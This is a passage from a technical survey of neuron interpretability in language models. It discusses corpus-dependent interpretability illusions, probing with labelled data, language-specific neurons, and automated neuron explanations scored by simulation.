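- A *dataset-level concept* also has a direction, but one that works only in the region where a particular corpus lies. The direction might track mathematics among Quora questions and be unrelated to it in novels.
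- A *local concept* is only a cluster. Sentences about mathematics lie close together, but no direction leads steadily towards more of them.

The ten sentences with the highest activations can look the same in all three cases, so the team used the whole range of activations to tell the cases apart. For each neuron and corpus, they sorted the sentences by activation, divided them into five equal groups (quintiles), and counted how often a given token occurred in each group. They took a steady rise or fall in the count from the lowest group to the highest as a sign of a concept direction. They repeated this for 915 tokens that occurred at least 100 times in every corpus.

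Five different counts can be ordered in 120 ways, one steadily rising and one steadily falling. If every order were equally likely, 2 in 120 neuron-token pairs (1.7%) would pass by chance. Between 22.7% and 29.6% of pairs passed in each corpus, and 1.9% passed in all four.

The 1.9% is far above chance, because the similar figure of 1.7% is the chance rate for only one corpus. The probability of a pair passing by chance in all four is (1/60)⁴, or about one in 13 million. With 768 neurons and 915 tokens there are about 700,000 pairs, so chance alone would probably not produce even one that passes in all four, whereas 1.9% of the pairs is about 13,000.

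A stricter baseline is how often four unrelated trends would coincide, given the high rates in single corpora. Multiplying the four rates gives 0.5%, about a quarter of the 1.9% observed. The directions of the trends are stronger evidence. In about 1.6% of all pairs, which is most of that 1.9%, the token's count rose in all four corpora or fell in all four, whereas unrelated trends would agree in direction only one time in eight. So BERT seems to have some global directions, although only about 7% of the trends found in a typical single corpus held in all four.

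That share could underestimate how many concepts are global, because a token with 100 occurrences has only about 20 per group, and random variation can easily break a real trend. A global trend that passed the test 60% of the time in each corpus would pass in all four only 13% of the time. The share could also be an overestimate, because the tokens with the most consistent trends were mostly common words such as "can", "is" and "that". Longer sentences contain more of nearly every word, so a single coordinate that tracked sentence length could produce hundreds of these trends, and the 13,000 pairs probably reflect far fewer separate concepts.

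### What carries over to feed-forward neurons

Vijayakumar includes the experiment in a survey of research on feed-forward layers, but the experiment studied coordinates of a sentence vector. Feed-forward neurons differ from other directions because an elementwise function is applied to them, and these coordinates have no such function. The finding that neurons are no better than random directions may therefore not apply to feed-forward neurons.

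Readers are also more likely to interpret a neuron by the sentence's topic when they see only one number per sentence. A feed-forward neuron has an activation at every token, so readers can see where in the sentence it responds. They can then more easily tell a neuron for quotation marks from one for songs. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked informally at two earlier layers and believed the illusion occurred there too, but they left token-level vectors to future work.

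The samples were also small. With 20 of 25 neuron sets readable, the true share could be anywhere from about 61% to 91%.

More fundamentally, the experiment compared lists without testing the hypotheses they suggested. Novels contain almost no questions about the meaning of songs, so the top sentences from novels had to be about something else, even if coordinate 221 responded perfectly to such questions. Given the three lists, the coordinate could be polysemantic and respond to all three things, it could respond to a broader property that nobody recognised, or it could have no stable meaning. A direct test would compare its activations on Wikipedia sentences about songs with those on other Wikipedia sentences.

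The warning still matters for feed-forward neurons, since neuron 111 of Pythia-70M also changed its apparent meaning with the corpus.

### Does a mixed corpus solve the problem?

One remedy is to draw the examples from many kinds of text. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, argue that their method may avoid the illusion partly for this reason. They examined how attention activates next-token neurons, feed-forward neurons that promote one token because their output vector closely matches that token's vector. For each neuron, they chose the 20 passages that activated it most out of 10,000 from the Pile. Each of the 50 sets of passages they checked drew on at least two of the Pile's component datasets, and the average was about four.

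A pattern that holds across four kinds of text is more convincing than one found in only one kind. But a set with 19 web pages and one court opinion would count as two sources, and some of the Pile's components are similar to each other. Neo and colleagues don't report how many components 20 random passages would cover, so it is hard to judge whether four is a lot. They acknowledge that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's highest activations all came from one kind of text.

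The BERT experiment suggests that when two corpora are pooled, a neuron's top ten sentences could often all come from one of them. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the ranges of the top ten activations for each neuron and each pair of corpora, and found that the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten top sentences from one corpus had higher activations than all ten from the other, so pooling the two would have produced the same list as using the corpus with the higher activations alone.

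Their other argument for next-token neurons is stronger. The promoted token follows from the neuron's weights, so it can't change with the corpus, although the text that activates the neuron can. One GPT-2 neuron in their study promotes "number" in both phrases like "peaked at number one" and phrases like "passport number". On a corpus of music journalism, it would probably look like a neuron for chart positions.

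Researchers now commonly mix corpora, as Liu and colleagues do, but unless they label each example with its source, nobody can tell whether a meaning appeared in every source or only in one.

### Evidence from newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the BERT experiment on the feed-forward neurons of a current model, but two studies from 2026 test related claims.

In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) changed the language of a text while keeping its meaning the same. Karne studied sparse autoencoder features of Google's Gemma-3-27B, with labels from Neuronpedia such as "political leaders", on 300 sentences with professional translations into Russian and Serbian. Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic, and a program can convert one to the other without changing a word. Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian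 paraphrase of it, and whose label described the content. If the label is right, the feature should also be active on the same sentence in Serbian.

In layer 53, a later layer, these features missed 7.3% of reworded English sentences, 15.4% of Russian ones, 25.6% of Serbian ones in Latin script and 34.6% of Serbian ones in Cyrillic. In layer 16, the rates were much closer, from 14.8% to 21.3%. The gap between English and Serbian is somewhat inflated, because Karne selected features that responded to English and Russian. That can't explain the difference between the two Serbian scripts, because neither was used in the selection.

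This is a milder failure than the one in BERT. The features were still active on roughly two-thirds or more of the Serbian sentences, so their labels were mostly right but too broad. The design is also better suited to showing this because the content stayed the same, whereas switching from Quora to novels changes everything at once.

The other study used feed-forward neurons. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, followed up on an earlier claim that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons can predict when it will give a false answer. For five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they trained classifiers to predict wrong answers from neuron activations weighted by the length of each neuron's output vector. They trained one classifier in each of six domains, including general knowledge, law and computer code, and tested each classifier in all six.

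Each classifier's score is how often it ranked a randomly chosen wrong answer above a randomly chosen right one; chance would give 50%. The classifiers averaged 78.3% within their training domain and 56.3% in other domains, with a clear drop in all five models. Transfer between law and science was better, at about 70%, but a few classifiers did far worse than chance, including one trained on code that scored 21% on moral questions.

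Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different domains involve different hallucination neurons, which may be right, but the task changed along with the text. Models had to identify the correct holding of a case in the legal questions, the sentiment of a phrase in the financial ones, and security flaws in the code ones. If a model's wrong answers in one task are mostly "yes", a classifier could do well by detecting "yes", and then do worse than chance in a task where most wrong answers are "no". Some tests also had few examples, as few as 26 for one model's moral questions.

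Retraining a classifier on the same domain with a different random seed also changed which neurons were selected, and only 47% of the neurons selected in either run were selected in both. A failure to transfer therefore shows that the classifier depends on its domain, but not that any particular neuron changed its meaning.

### Testing a hypothesis across corpora

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend working with several datasets, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) repeats the advice, with a careful choice of dataset as the alternative. Reading a separate list for each corpus is a start, but it leads to the same difficulty as with coordinate 221, where the lists differ and nobody can tell what that means. It is more informative to form a hypothesis on one source and test it on the others:

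1. Choose sources that differ in subject and style, and check that the property of interest is likely to occur in at least two of them.
2. Read examples from one source only. Write down the hypothesis and an activation threshold before looking at the rest.
3. In each of the other sources, measure precision and recall for the property at the same threshold.
4. Read the strongest activations in each source that the hypothesis doesn't cover.
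5. Report the results separately for each source.

Using the same activation threshold for every corpus is important because any corpus has ten highest-activating sentences, however weak the activations are. If a neuron's activation reaches 8 on forum questions but never exceeds 0.5 on novels, its top ten sentences from novels are weak evidence of what it responds to.

For example, suppose an analyst has read forum questions and believes that an (invented) neuron responds to song titles. Testing it on equal amounts of text from three sources gives these results:

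| Source | Activations above the threshold, per million tokens | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum questions (used to form the hypothesis) | 400 | 85% | 70% |
| Encyclopaedia | 550 | 20% | 65% |
| Novels | 10 | 0% | No song titles in the sample |

The similar recall in the first two sources supports the hypothesis that the neuron responds to song titles. If recall had fallen to 10% in the encyclopaedia, the label would have been too broad, as with Karne's features, and the analyst should have limited it to forum questions. The low precision in the encyclopaedia means that the neuron also responds to something else, which is rare on the forum. Recall can't be measured on the novels because they contain no song titles, but they show that the neuron is almost inactive on that kind of text. Pooling the three sources would give a precision of 47%, which is not close to the figure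 for any of them.

The next step would be to read the encyclopaedia activations that did not fall on song titles (440 per million tokens). If most of them fall on the titles of films and books, "titles of creative works" would be a better hypothesis. But that hypothesis would be based partly on the encyclopaedia, so the same text can't be used to confirm it, and it is worth keeping one source unread until the end for that test.

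## Building a labelled dataset for one property

The methods described so far start from a neuron and look for a property that explains its activations. An analyst can also start from a property, label some text for it, and look for neurons whose activations separate the text that has the property (the positives) from the text that doesn't (the negatives). This only tests properties the analyst thought of, but it gives a score that other people can check, and it can quickly pick out a few neurons from hundreds of thousands.

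Gurnee and colleagues searched for over 100 properties in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The properties included natural and programming languages, parts of speech, compound words, LaTeX markup, the source of a document and facts about people. For each property, they trained simple classifiers on neuron activations and tested them on held-out text.

### Labels and their errors

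Some labels come with the text, such as the language of a Europarl document. The team used pattern-matching rules for capital letters and digits, an annotated collection of sentences for grammar, and Wikidata, a public database, for the gender and occupation of people named in the Pile. For code, they used a program that recognises programming languages and kept only the files it classified with over 90% confidence.

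Label errors limit the score even a perfect neuron can reach. A Python file contains comments and licence notices in English, so a neuron that responds to all Python code and nothing else will miss many tokens labelled "Python". HTML and XML files often contain a lot of ordinary prose, which is probably why the classifiers were least accurate on them.

The analyst must also decide which tokens to label. For facts about people, the team used only the surname tokens, because a first name alone often reveals a person's gender.

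### Choosing the negatives

The choice of negatives determines which other explanations the dataset can rule out. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a search for neurons that respond to politicians. If the dataset contains only the names of politicians and other people, a neuron that responds to anything political will separate the two groups as well as a neuron specific to politicians would. Revealing the difference would require negatives such as "The Democratic Party", which are political but are not people. If the negatives are random tokens instead, very few will be people's names, so a neuron that responds to any person will also appear to be specific to politicians.

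| Negatives | Would a neuron for "person" pass? | Would a neuron for "political" pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Names of people who aren't politicians | no | yes |
| Random tokens | yes | yes |
| Political text without politicians' names | yes | no |
| Equal parts of the first and third groups | no | no |

The team's own dataset of occupations has the first weakness, since it contains only names from six occupations. A similar weakness probably explains a result for athletes. The team looked for neurons that distinguish the players of five sports, then computed each neuron's average activation on every token in the vocabulary. Most of these neurons responded to a sport in general, including words that aren't names. The ice hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada. All the negatives were players of other sports, presumably with fewer Canadians, so the dataset could not separate a response to ice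 hockey from a response to Canada.

For grammatical properties, the negatives most similar to the target usually belong to the same word class. To find neurons for the past tense, the team took negatives only from other verbs, because otherwise any neuron that responds to verbs in general would have passed. For the numerators of fractions in LaTeX, half the negatives were tokens from denominators and half were random. This mixture seems a good default, because similar tokens help rule out the closest alternative explanations and random tokens give some idea of how the neuron behaves elsewhere. Reporting the activation frequency separately for each group of negatives also helps, since a pooled score can hide failure on one group.

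### Minimal pairs

The closest possible negative example differs from a positive one only in the property itself, and the two texts form a minimal pair. For the past tense, one could subtract the neuron's activation on "approves" in "The committee approves" from its activation on "approved" in "The committee approved". The subject matter, the position and the preceding words are the same in both texts, so they can't explain the difference in activation.

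The two words in a pair can still differ in more than one way. "Approved" is in the past tense but also ends in "ed", so a neuron that responds only to that spelling would look like a past-tense neuron. Adding pairs such as "wrote" and "writes" would separate the two cases, because "wrote" is in the past tense but doesn't end in "ed". The compound-word passages described earlier use a looser version of this method, because each negative shares one word with the compound but comes from a different sentence.

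Minimal pairs are good at ruling out rival explanations, but they don't show how a neuron responds to other text. The same is true of the near misses that neuron 111 of Pythia-70M passed.

### Scores for ranking neurons

The simplest score is the difference of means, which is a neuron's average activation on the positives minus its average on the negatives. It doesn't account for spread. For example, neuron A might average 6 on positives and 4 on negatives with a standard deviation of 4, while neuron B averages 1 and 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A scores twice as high as B, even though A's positives and negatives overlap heavily and B's barely overlap.

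Mutual information, used earlier to find neurons that respond to position, can also measure the dependence between an activation and a label. It can detect a neuron whose activation is moderate on positive examples and either low or high on negative ones, which the difference of means could miss. But activations are continuous, so calculating mutual information requires an approximation that takes much longer.

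To calculate average precision, the analyst sorts all examples by activation, from highest to lowest, computes the precision of the list down to each positive example, and averages these values. If the positives are three French sentences among ten, at ranks 1, 2 and 4, the precisions are 1, 1 and 0.75, and the average is 0.92. If the French sentences are at ranks 1, 5 and 10, the average falls to 0.57. A neuron unrelated to the label has an average precision of about the share of positives in the dataset.

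*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) describes an earlier method that ranked neurons by average precision for a language and kept 2,000 from the top and bottom of the list. Neurons at the bottom are useful because unusually low activation can also indicate that a text is in French, for example. According to the paper, the method gives no clear rule for how many neurons to take from each end. The paper instead uses the correlation ratio, computed on 1,000 sentences in each of five languages. This is essentially the variance reduction used in the study of GPT-2 neurons. It ignores sign, so one ranking captures both unusually high and unusually low activation, but the analyst still has to choose a cutoff.

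A sparse probe can combine several neurons. It is a classifier that computes

probability of the property = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b + w₁a₁ + … + w_k a_k

Here a₁ to a_k are the activations of k neurons, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. With k = 1, the probe is a threshold on a single neuron. With larger k, the difficulty is choosing the neurons. A layer of Pythia-6.9B has 16,384 neurons, and so over 700 billion possible sets of three.

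Gurnee and colleagues compared several ways of choosing. They scored each probe by F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). The table gives the average F1 over all models and properties, using the best layer for each combination.

| How the neurons were chosen | F1 with 1 neuron | F1 with 8 neurons | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference of means | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
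| F-statistic (variation between groups relative to variation within them) | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32 |
| Largest weights in a probe that uses many neurons | 0.818 | 0.906 | 8 |
| Search for the provably best set, with a time limit | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53 |

The difference of means works as well as any other method for finding one neuron, in a tiny fraction of the time the slowest methods take. But the comparison is biased in its favour, because the team first used it to cut each layer to a shortlist of 1,024 neurons, or 50 for the slowest method. This might have excluded neurons that only mutual information could have found.

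The random neurons probably came from the same shortlist, which would partly explain their high scores. But a probe with eight of them reached 0.755, so a good score doesn't show that the chosen neurons specialise in the property. One way to check whether they do is to run control tasks, which repeat the procedure with meaningless labels.

F1 also depends on the share of positive examples in the dataset. Labelling every example as positive gives an F1 of 0.33 if 20% of the examples are positive and 0.67 if half are, so scores from datasets with different shares of positives aren't comparable.

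A sparse probe may also leave out neurons that matter. If two neurons respond to French in the same way, the second adds almost nothing once the first is in the probe, so the search is more likely to select a neuron that corrects the first's mistakes. To find all the neurons that matter, the analyst has to remove the chosen ones and run the search again.

### When no single neuron is enough

Several neurons together can identify a property that none of them identifies alone. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that activate on the phrase "social security" and mostly stay inactive when only one of its words is present. All three are polysemantic, and some other text activates them more strongly than this phrase does. But the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the sample.

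Suppose three neurons each output 2 on "social security" and up to 4 on other phrases, and no two neurons share any of those other phrases. No threshold on a single neuron isolates "social security", because other phrases reach higher values. But the sum of the three outputs is 6 on "social security" and at most 4 on anything else, so a threshold of 5 on the sum isolates it. The model can use this arrangement because only one two-word phrase can end at any given token, so the neurons' other phrases never occur at the same time.

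This is good evidence of superposition, but a probe that needs several neurons doesn't always indicate it. A property such as "athlete" could be the union of several narrower ones, with one neuron for each sport. The analyst can check this by looking at which neurons are active on each positive example. In a union, usually only one is active at a time, whereas in superposition all of them are. The check doesn't work for a property that requires several others at once. A probe for living female footballers might use one neuron for living people, one for women and one for football, and all three would be active on every positive example.

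The search can also fail. The team looked for a neuron that responds to false statements, using true and false completions of factual sentences. Probes with few neurons did poorly, and accuracy kept rising until it reached 90% with about 1,024 neurons. The team think the large probe was detecting something like how unexpected a completion was, not whether it was false. They also found no small set of neurons for common prefixes and suffixes, perhaps because the token's own vector already contains that information.

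### What averaging over a passage conceals

Some properties, such as being in French, belong to a whole passage. For these, researchers usually average each neuron's activations over the passage and compare the averages. Gurnee and colleagues did this for languages, code and document sources. They warn that the average can't distinguish a neuron for French from a neuron for French nouns. If a fifth of French tokens are nouns, a neuron that outputs 5 on nouns and 0 elsewhere has the same average as one that outputs 1 on every French token.

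Averaging also makes weak tendencies look strong. If a neuron's activations are only 0.2 standard deviations higher on French tokens than on others, the best threshold classifies single tokens correctly about 54% of the time. Averaging over 500 independent tokens reduces the random variation by a factor of about 22, which puts the two groups 4.5 standard deviations apart and raises the accuracy to almost 99%. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring tokens aren't independent, but a neuron can still classify passages very well without responding to French in any obvious way.

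Using the highest activation in each passage largely avoids the second problem but not the first, because almost every French passage contains a noun. It also means that a single French name could make an English passage look French. The best check is to go back to the individual tokens, as the team did for the neurons they studied closely, including their French and Go neurons.

### What precision and recall suggest about the neuron

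A neuron rarely fits the label exactly, and the kind of error suggests how the label should change. High recall with low precision means the neuron responds to the property but also to other text. It may respond to a broader property, or it may be polysemantic. Low recall with high precision suggests that the neuron responds to a narrower property, such as French nouns rather than all French text.

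Gurnee and colleagues give an example of each from Pythia-6.9B. Neuron 8915 in layer 8 had high recall and low precision for passive verbs. It activated on every passive verb they examined, but also on neighbouring prepositions and on past participles that modify a noun, as in "the letter written yesterday". Neuron 7566 in layer 9 had high precision and low recall for verbs. It responded to most verbs, especially infinitives, but not to passive verbs or some kinds of participle. Neither neuron matches a standard grammatical category, although each could probably be described in a sentence.

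Reading the false positives helps to distinguish a neuron that responds to a broader property from a polysemantic one. Neuron 8915 seems to respond to a broader property, because its false positives include participles, which are closely related to passive verbs. The compound-word neurons all had higher recall than precision too, but their false positives were unrelated phrases, which suggests polysemanticity. False positives on neighbouring tokens may have a simpler cause, such as a neuron responding to a passive construction one token after the labelled one.

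### The base-rate trap

Precision depends on how common the property is in the dataset, known as its base rate, and a labelled dataset usually makes the property far more common than it really is. If a share b of tokens has the property, and the neuron is active on a share r of positives and a share f of negatives, then

precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

If a property covers 0.1% of natural text, a million tokens would contain 1,000 positives and 999,000 negatives. A neuron that is active on 95% of positives and 0.1% of negatives would be active on 950 of the positives and 999 of the negatives, so its precision would be 49%. On a dataset with equal numbers of positives and negatives, the same neuron would have a precision of 99.9%.

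| Share of positives | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.97 |
| 20% | 99.6% | 0.97 |
| 1% | 91% | 0.93 |
| 0.1% | 49% | 0.64 |
| 0.01% | 9% | 0.16 |

Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to the titles of scientific papers. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95, but fewer than half of its activations were on titles. The rest were on section headings. Almost all random tokens from a paper are ordinary text or mathematics, so few negatives were headings, and activations on headings hardly affected the score. "Title or heading" would have been a better label, and the analyst would have found it sooner by including more headings among the negatives.

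Correcting for the base rate requires an accurate estimate of f, the fraction of negatives that activate the neuron, which a small dataset can't provide. If a neuron is inactive on all of 1,000 random negatives, f could still be as high as 0.3% by the 3/N rule. For a property that covers 0.1% of text, the precision could then be as low as 24%. It is safer to run the neuron on natural text, take a random sample of its activations above the threshold, and label those. Labelling 100 activations gives the precision to within about ten percentage points.

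### Neurons for one language

Languages are a popular target for this kind of search because the labels cost nothing and there are many categories to compare. The most widely used method comes from Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*. They measured the activation frequency p of each neuron on text in each language, divided these frequencies by their sum to get shares q, and computed the entropy of the shares:

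entropy = −Σ q ln q

Low entropy means the neuron's activity is concentrated in a few languages. For example, a neuron with frequencies of 0.30 in one language and 0.01 in each of three others has shares of 0.91, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.03, and an entropy of 0.40. The maximum entropy for four languages is ln 4, or 1.39, which occurs when all the frequencies are equal.

| Activation frequency in four languages | Entropy |
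|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.40 |
| 0.003, 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.0001 | 0.40 |
| 0.30, 0.30, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.84 |
| 0.90, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 1.24 |
| 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 1.39 |

The second neuron in the table has the same entropy as the first but is almost never active. To exclude such neurons, Tang and colleagues required a neuron's frequency in at least one language to exceed the 95th percentile of all frequencies. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, that percentile was 0.515, so even the first neuron would have failed. A neuron that responded only to French nouns would also fail, because nouns make up far less than half of any text. The method is limited to neurons that are active on most tokens of a language. For gated models, it tests only whether the gate factor is above zero, so it would also miss a neuron that is active equally often in every language but much more strongly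 in one.

Among the neurons that met the frequency requirement, they kept those with the lowest entropy, up to 1% of all neurons. Using 100 million Wikipedia tokens in each of seven languages, they selected about 23,000 of LLaMA-2's 2.29 million neurons. English had 836, and the other six languages had between 4,980 and 6,154 each. These counts add up to about 34,500, so each selected neuron is assigned to 1.5 languages on average. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) notes that a neuron shared by several languages still counts as specific to each of them if its entropy is low enough.

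The 1% cutoff largely determines the total of 23,000, so the total is not a finding. The low count for English is more interesting. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model needs fewer dedicated neurons for its dominant language. Alternatively, neurons active on English may often be active on other languages too, since Wikipedia articles in every language contain English names and titles. That would raise their entropy even if they mainly processed English.

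The team acknowledge that the score also depends on which languages are compared. For example, a neuron with a frequency of 0.60 in both Spanish and Portuguese and 0.01 in every other language would have an entropy of 0.24 across Spanish, English, Chinese and Japanese, and would look specific to Spanish. If Portuguese replaced English, its entropy would rise to 0.78.

In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 21 languages, which makes such relationships visible. In Llama-3.1-8B, Swedish and Danish shared 290 neurons, about three-quarters of each language's total. Without Danish in the comparison, the method would probably have labelled many of these as Swedish. The selected neurons were mostly in later layers, whereas Tang and colleagues had found them in both the earliest and the latest layers. The models, languages and text all differed, so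 it's hard to say why.

The entropy weights every language equally, regardless of how common it is, so a neuron that looks specific to a rare language may still activate mostly on other text.

### Programming languages

Two studies applied the entropy method to code. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) reports that the method's results depend heavily on its thresholds. With the default settings, the method required an activation frequency above 0.531 in CodeLlama 7B and 0.554 in Llama 3.1 8B, and selected around 400 neurons. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2026) selected between 1,260 and 2,752 for each of five programming languages in Llama 3.1 8B. They also counted units in the attention layers, which probably explains part of the difference.

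Yin and colleagues concluded that the selected neurons were not reliably specific, partly because switching off the Java neurons slightly improved the model's Java code. They blame constructs that programming languages share, such as "for" and "while" loops, and shared fragments of variable names. A neuron that responds to "for" in every language is not specific to any of them, so its high entropy seems correct. The frequency requirement is probably a bigger problem, because Java and C++ share so many tokens that few neurons could be active on most tokens of one and stay inactive on the other.

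Their alternative multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the size of the loss gradient, which is how much the model's prediction error would change if the activation changed slightly. They average this product over code samples in each language to get the neuron's score for that language. A neuron counts as language-specific if its highest score is at least 1.5 times its second highest, and they keep the top 1% by score. In Llama 3.1 8B this gave 4,656 neurons for Python and 315 for Go, a ratio of almost 15 to 1, compared with about 2 to 1 for the entropy method.

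Yin and colleagues attribute this imbalance to stronger activations on Python, which is a reason to distrust the counts. If every neuron scored 1.6 times higher on Python than on any other language, every neuron would count as a Python neuron, even though none favoured Python more than the others did. Dividing each score by the average score for that language would remove this effect.

### Script, tokenisation and topic

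Texts in different languages also differ in script, tokenization, and often topic. A neuron that responds to any of these can look like a language neuron. Tang and colleagues found that Chinese and Japanese shared about a quarter of their neurons, which they suggested was due to shared characters. If so, the shared neurons might respond to the characters rather than to either language.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, tested this by using a program to convert text in Hindi and other languages to Latin letters, which changed the script but kept the sentences the same. They then selected language neurons separately for the original and converted versions, and measured overlap as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap between the two sets was typically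 below 0.3, and the overlap between converted text and English was near zero.

They describe the two sets as nearly disjoint, which seems somewhat too strong, because an overlap of 0.3 between sets of the same size means that 46% of each set is shared. By the same measure, Swedish and Danish overlap by about 0.61 in Llama-3.1-8B. Mechanically converted Hindi also looks different from the Hindi people type in Latin letters, so the model may have seen little text like it. Still, a label such as "Hindi neuron" is clearly too broad if half or more of the set changes with the alphabet. Karne found a similar but milder effect for Serbian in its two scripts.

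*A Computational Approach to Language Contact* (2026) applied the entropy method to ParsBERT, a model trained only on Persian. Japanese had more "specific" neurons than any other language in almost every layer, while English, French, German and Turkish had few or none. The paper attributes this to differences in script. A model can learn little Japanese from Persian text, so these neurons more likely respond to unfamiliar characters than to the language itself.

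Tokenisation is harder to separate from script. Gurgurov and colleagues found 1,492 neurons for Tibetan in Llama-3.1-8B, more than for Hindi (781) or Chinese (681), and suggest that complex scripts require dedicated neurons. But tokenisers often lack whole tokens for characters in rare scripts and split those characters into bytes. Every Tibetan character begins with the same byte, so a neuron that responded to that byte could be active on a large share of Tibetan tokens. The method would label it a Tibetan neuron even though it was a token detector.

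When Verma and colleagues shuffled the words of each sentence, the overlap with the original sets stayed moderate to high, and often exceeded 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts. This supports the idea that many of these neurons respond to tokens. Verma and colleagues argue that script has an effect beyond tokenisation, because the overlap between original and converted text never rises much above 0.3, even in the middle and later layers. That argument isn't conclusive, since later layers can still have access to the current token's identity. A more direct test would keep the script and split the same words into smaller tokens, which most tokenizers' vocabularies allow.

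Topic is easier to control. Wikipedia articles in Japanese and in Spanish cover different people and places, so a neuron for Japanese geography could be mistaken for a neuron for the Japanese language. Verma and colleagues removed this difference by using translations of the same sentences, although translated text can have a style of its own.

*Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate language from culture after the search. It computes the same entropy over texts from different cultures, selects the neurons with low scores, and removes those the entropy method had already selected for the associated language. It treats the remaining neurons as purely cultural, but which ones remain depends on the language cutoff. A neuron that just misses the cutoff stays in the cultural set even if it responds mainly to the language. Texts about one culture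 in several languages, and about several cultures in one language, would test the distinction directly.

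## Writing a description and scoring it on held-out text

A written description can express any pattern that a reader notices in a neuron's examples, whereas a search with labelled text can only find properties that the analyst thought of beforehand. To test a description, an analyst or a language model uses it to predict where the neuron will be active in other text, then compares the prediction with the real activations.

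A description has to be scored on held-out text, because it can fit the examples it was based on and little else. If a neuron responds to all place names but its top 20 examples happen to be about Canada, the description "Canadian text" fits all 20 but misses the neuron's responses to other place names.

### From a pattern to a testable sentence

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) treats a description as a set of phrases that should all activate the neuron, while nothing else should. Many descriptions are too vague to define such a set. The paper's examples include "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron, and "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might mean all Italian food or only pizza toppings. Over 30% of the descriptions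 in the dataset it examines contain "related to".

A more testable version would name the token on which the neuron is active, the required context and the most similar cases in which the neuron is inactive. A reader can check "the full stop at the end of a sentence, but not in abbreviations or decimals" with a few short sentences. For a gated neuron, the description should also give the sign of the activation.

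Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as computer code, may be better than English for describing neurons. That would suit spelling patterns, but it is hard to see how to write a program for "something is part of a group", a pattern Geva and colleagues reported.

### GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated both the writing and the scoring. They described all 307,200 feed-forward neurons of GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, using GPT-4, then a far more capable model. Their corpus was small. According to Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, it had 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens from the model's training data, or about 3.8 million tokens. The procedure had four steps:

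1. Find the five excerpts that contain the neuron's highest activations.
2. Show them to GPT-4 as a list of tokens, each followed by its activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and ask for a short description.
3. Give only the description to GPT-4 again and have it predict the activation at every token of other excerpts. This step is called simulation.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations, which is the description's score.

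Suppose the description is "months" and the neuron behaves as follows on one sentence:

| | The | meeting | in | March | was | moved | to | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The correlation is 0.85, although the neuron responds three times as strongly to "March" as to "May". Multiplying all the real activations by ten would not change the correlation, so the score measures the pattern of activations and not their size.

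Most scores were far lower than this. The average was 0.151, so the predictions typically accounted for only a few per cent of the variation in activation. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, and that most of these neurons were "not very interesting". GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did.

A low score can mean that the neuron has no simple pattern, that GPT-4 missed the pattern, or that the simulation failed to apply a good description. Lee and colleagues tested how much the score depends on the format of the examples by replacing the long list of numbers with plain text followed by the most active tokens. This raised the average score for randomly chosen neurons from 0.096 to 0.125 when the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions. It made no clear difference when GPT-4 wrote them, so a confusing format was probably not the main reason for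 GPT-4's low scores.

They also had five team members rate descriptions from 1 to 5 while looking at the neurons' activations in OpenAI's online viewer. GPT-4's descriptions from the original format averaged 4.37. Descriptions of neurons selected the same way had an average simulation score of only 0.23 when GPT-3.5 predicted the activations. The weaker simulator may explain part of this gap, but a description can evidently convince a reader and still predict activations badly.

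Bills and colleagues also looked for directions that were easier to describe than neurons. They started from a random direction in layer 10, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the direction to better fit the activations predicted from the description, and repeated these steps. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, report an average score of 0.718 for these directions, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The procedure can therefore produce high scores when a suitable direction exists. But the team chose these directions to be easy to describe, so their scores don't show how much of the layer's activity can be described.

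### Top examples and random text give different scores

The scores also depend on which held-out excerpts the simulation covers. Bills and colleagues used random excerpts alone and also equal numbers of random and top-activating excerpts. Atkinson and Feucht note that scores were higher when top-activating excerpts were included.

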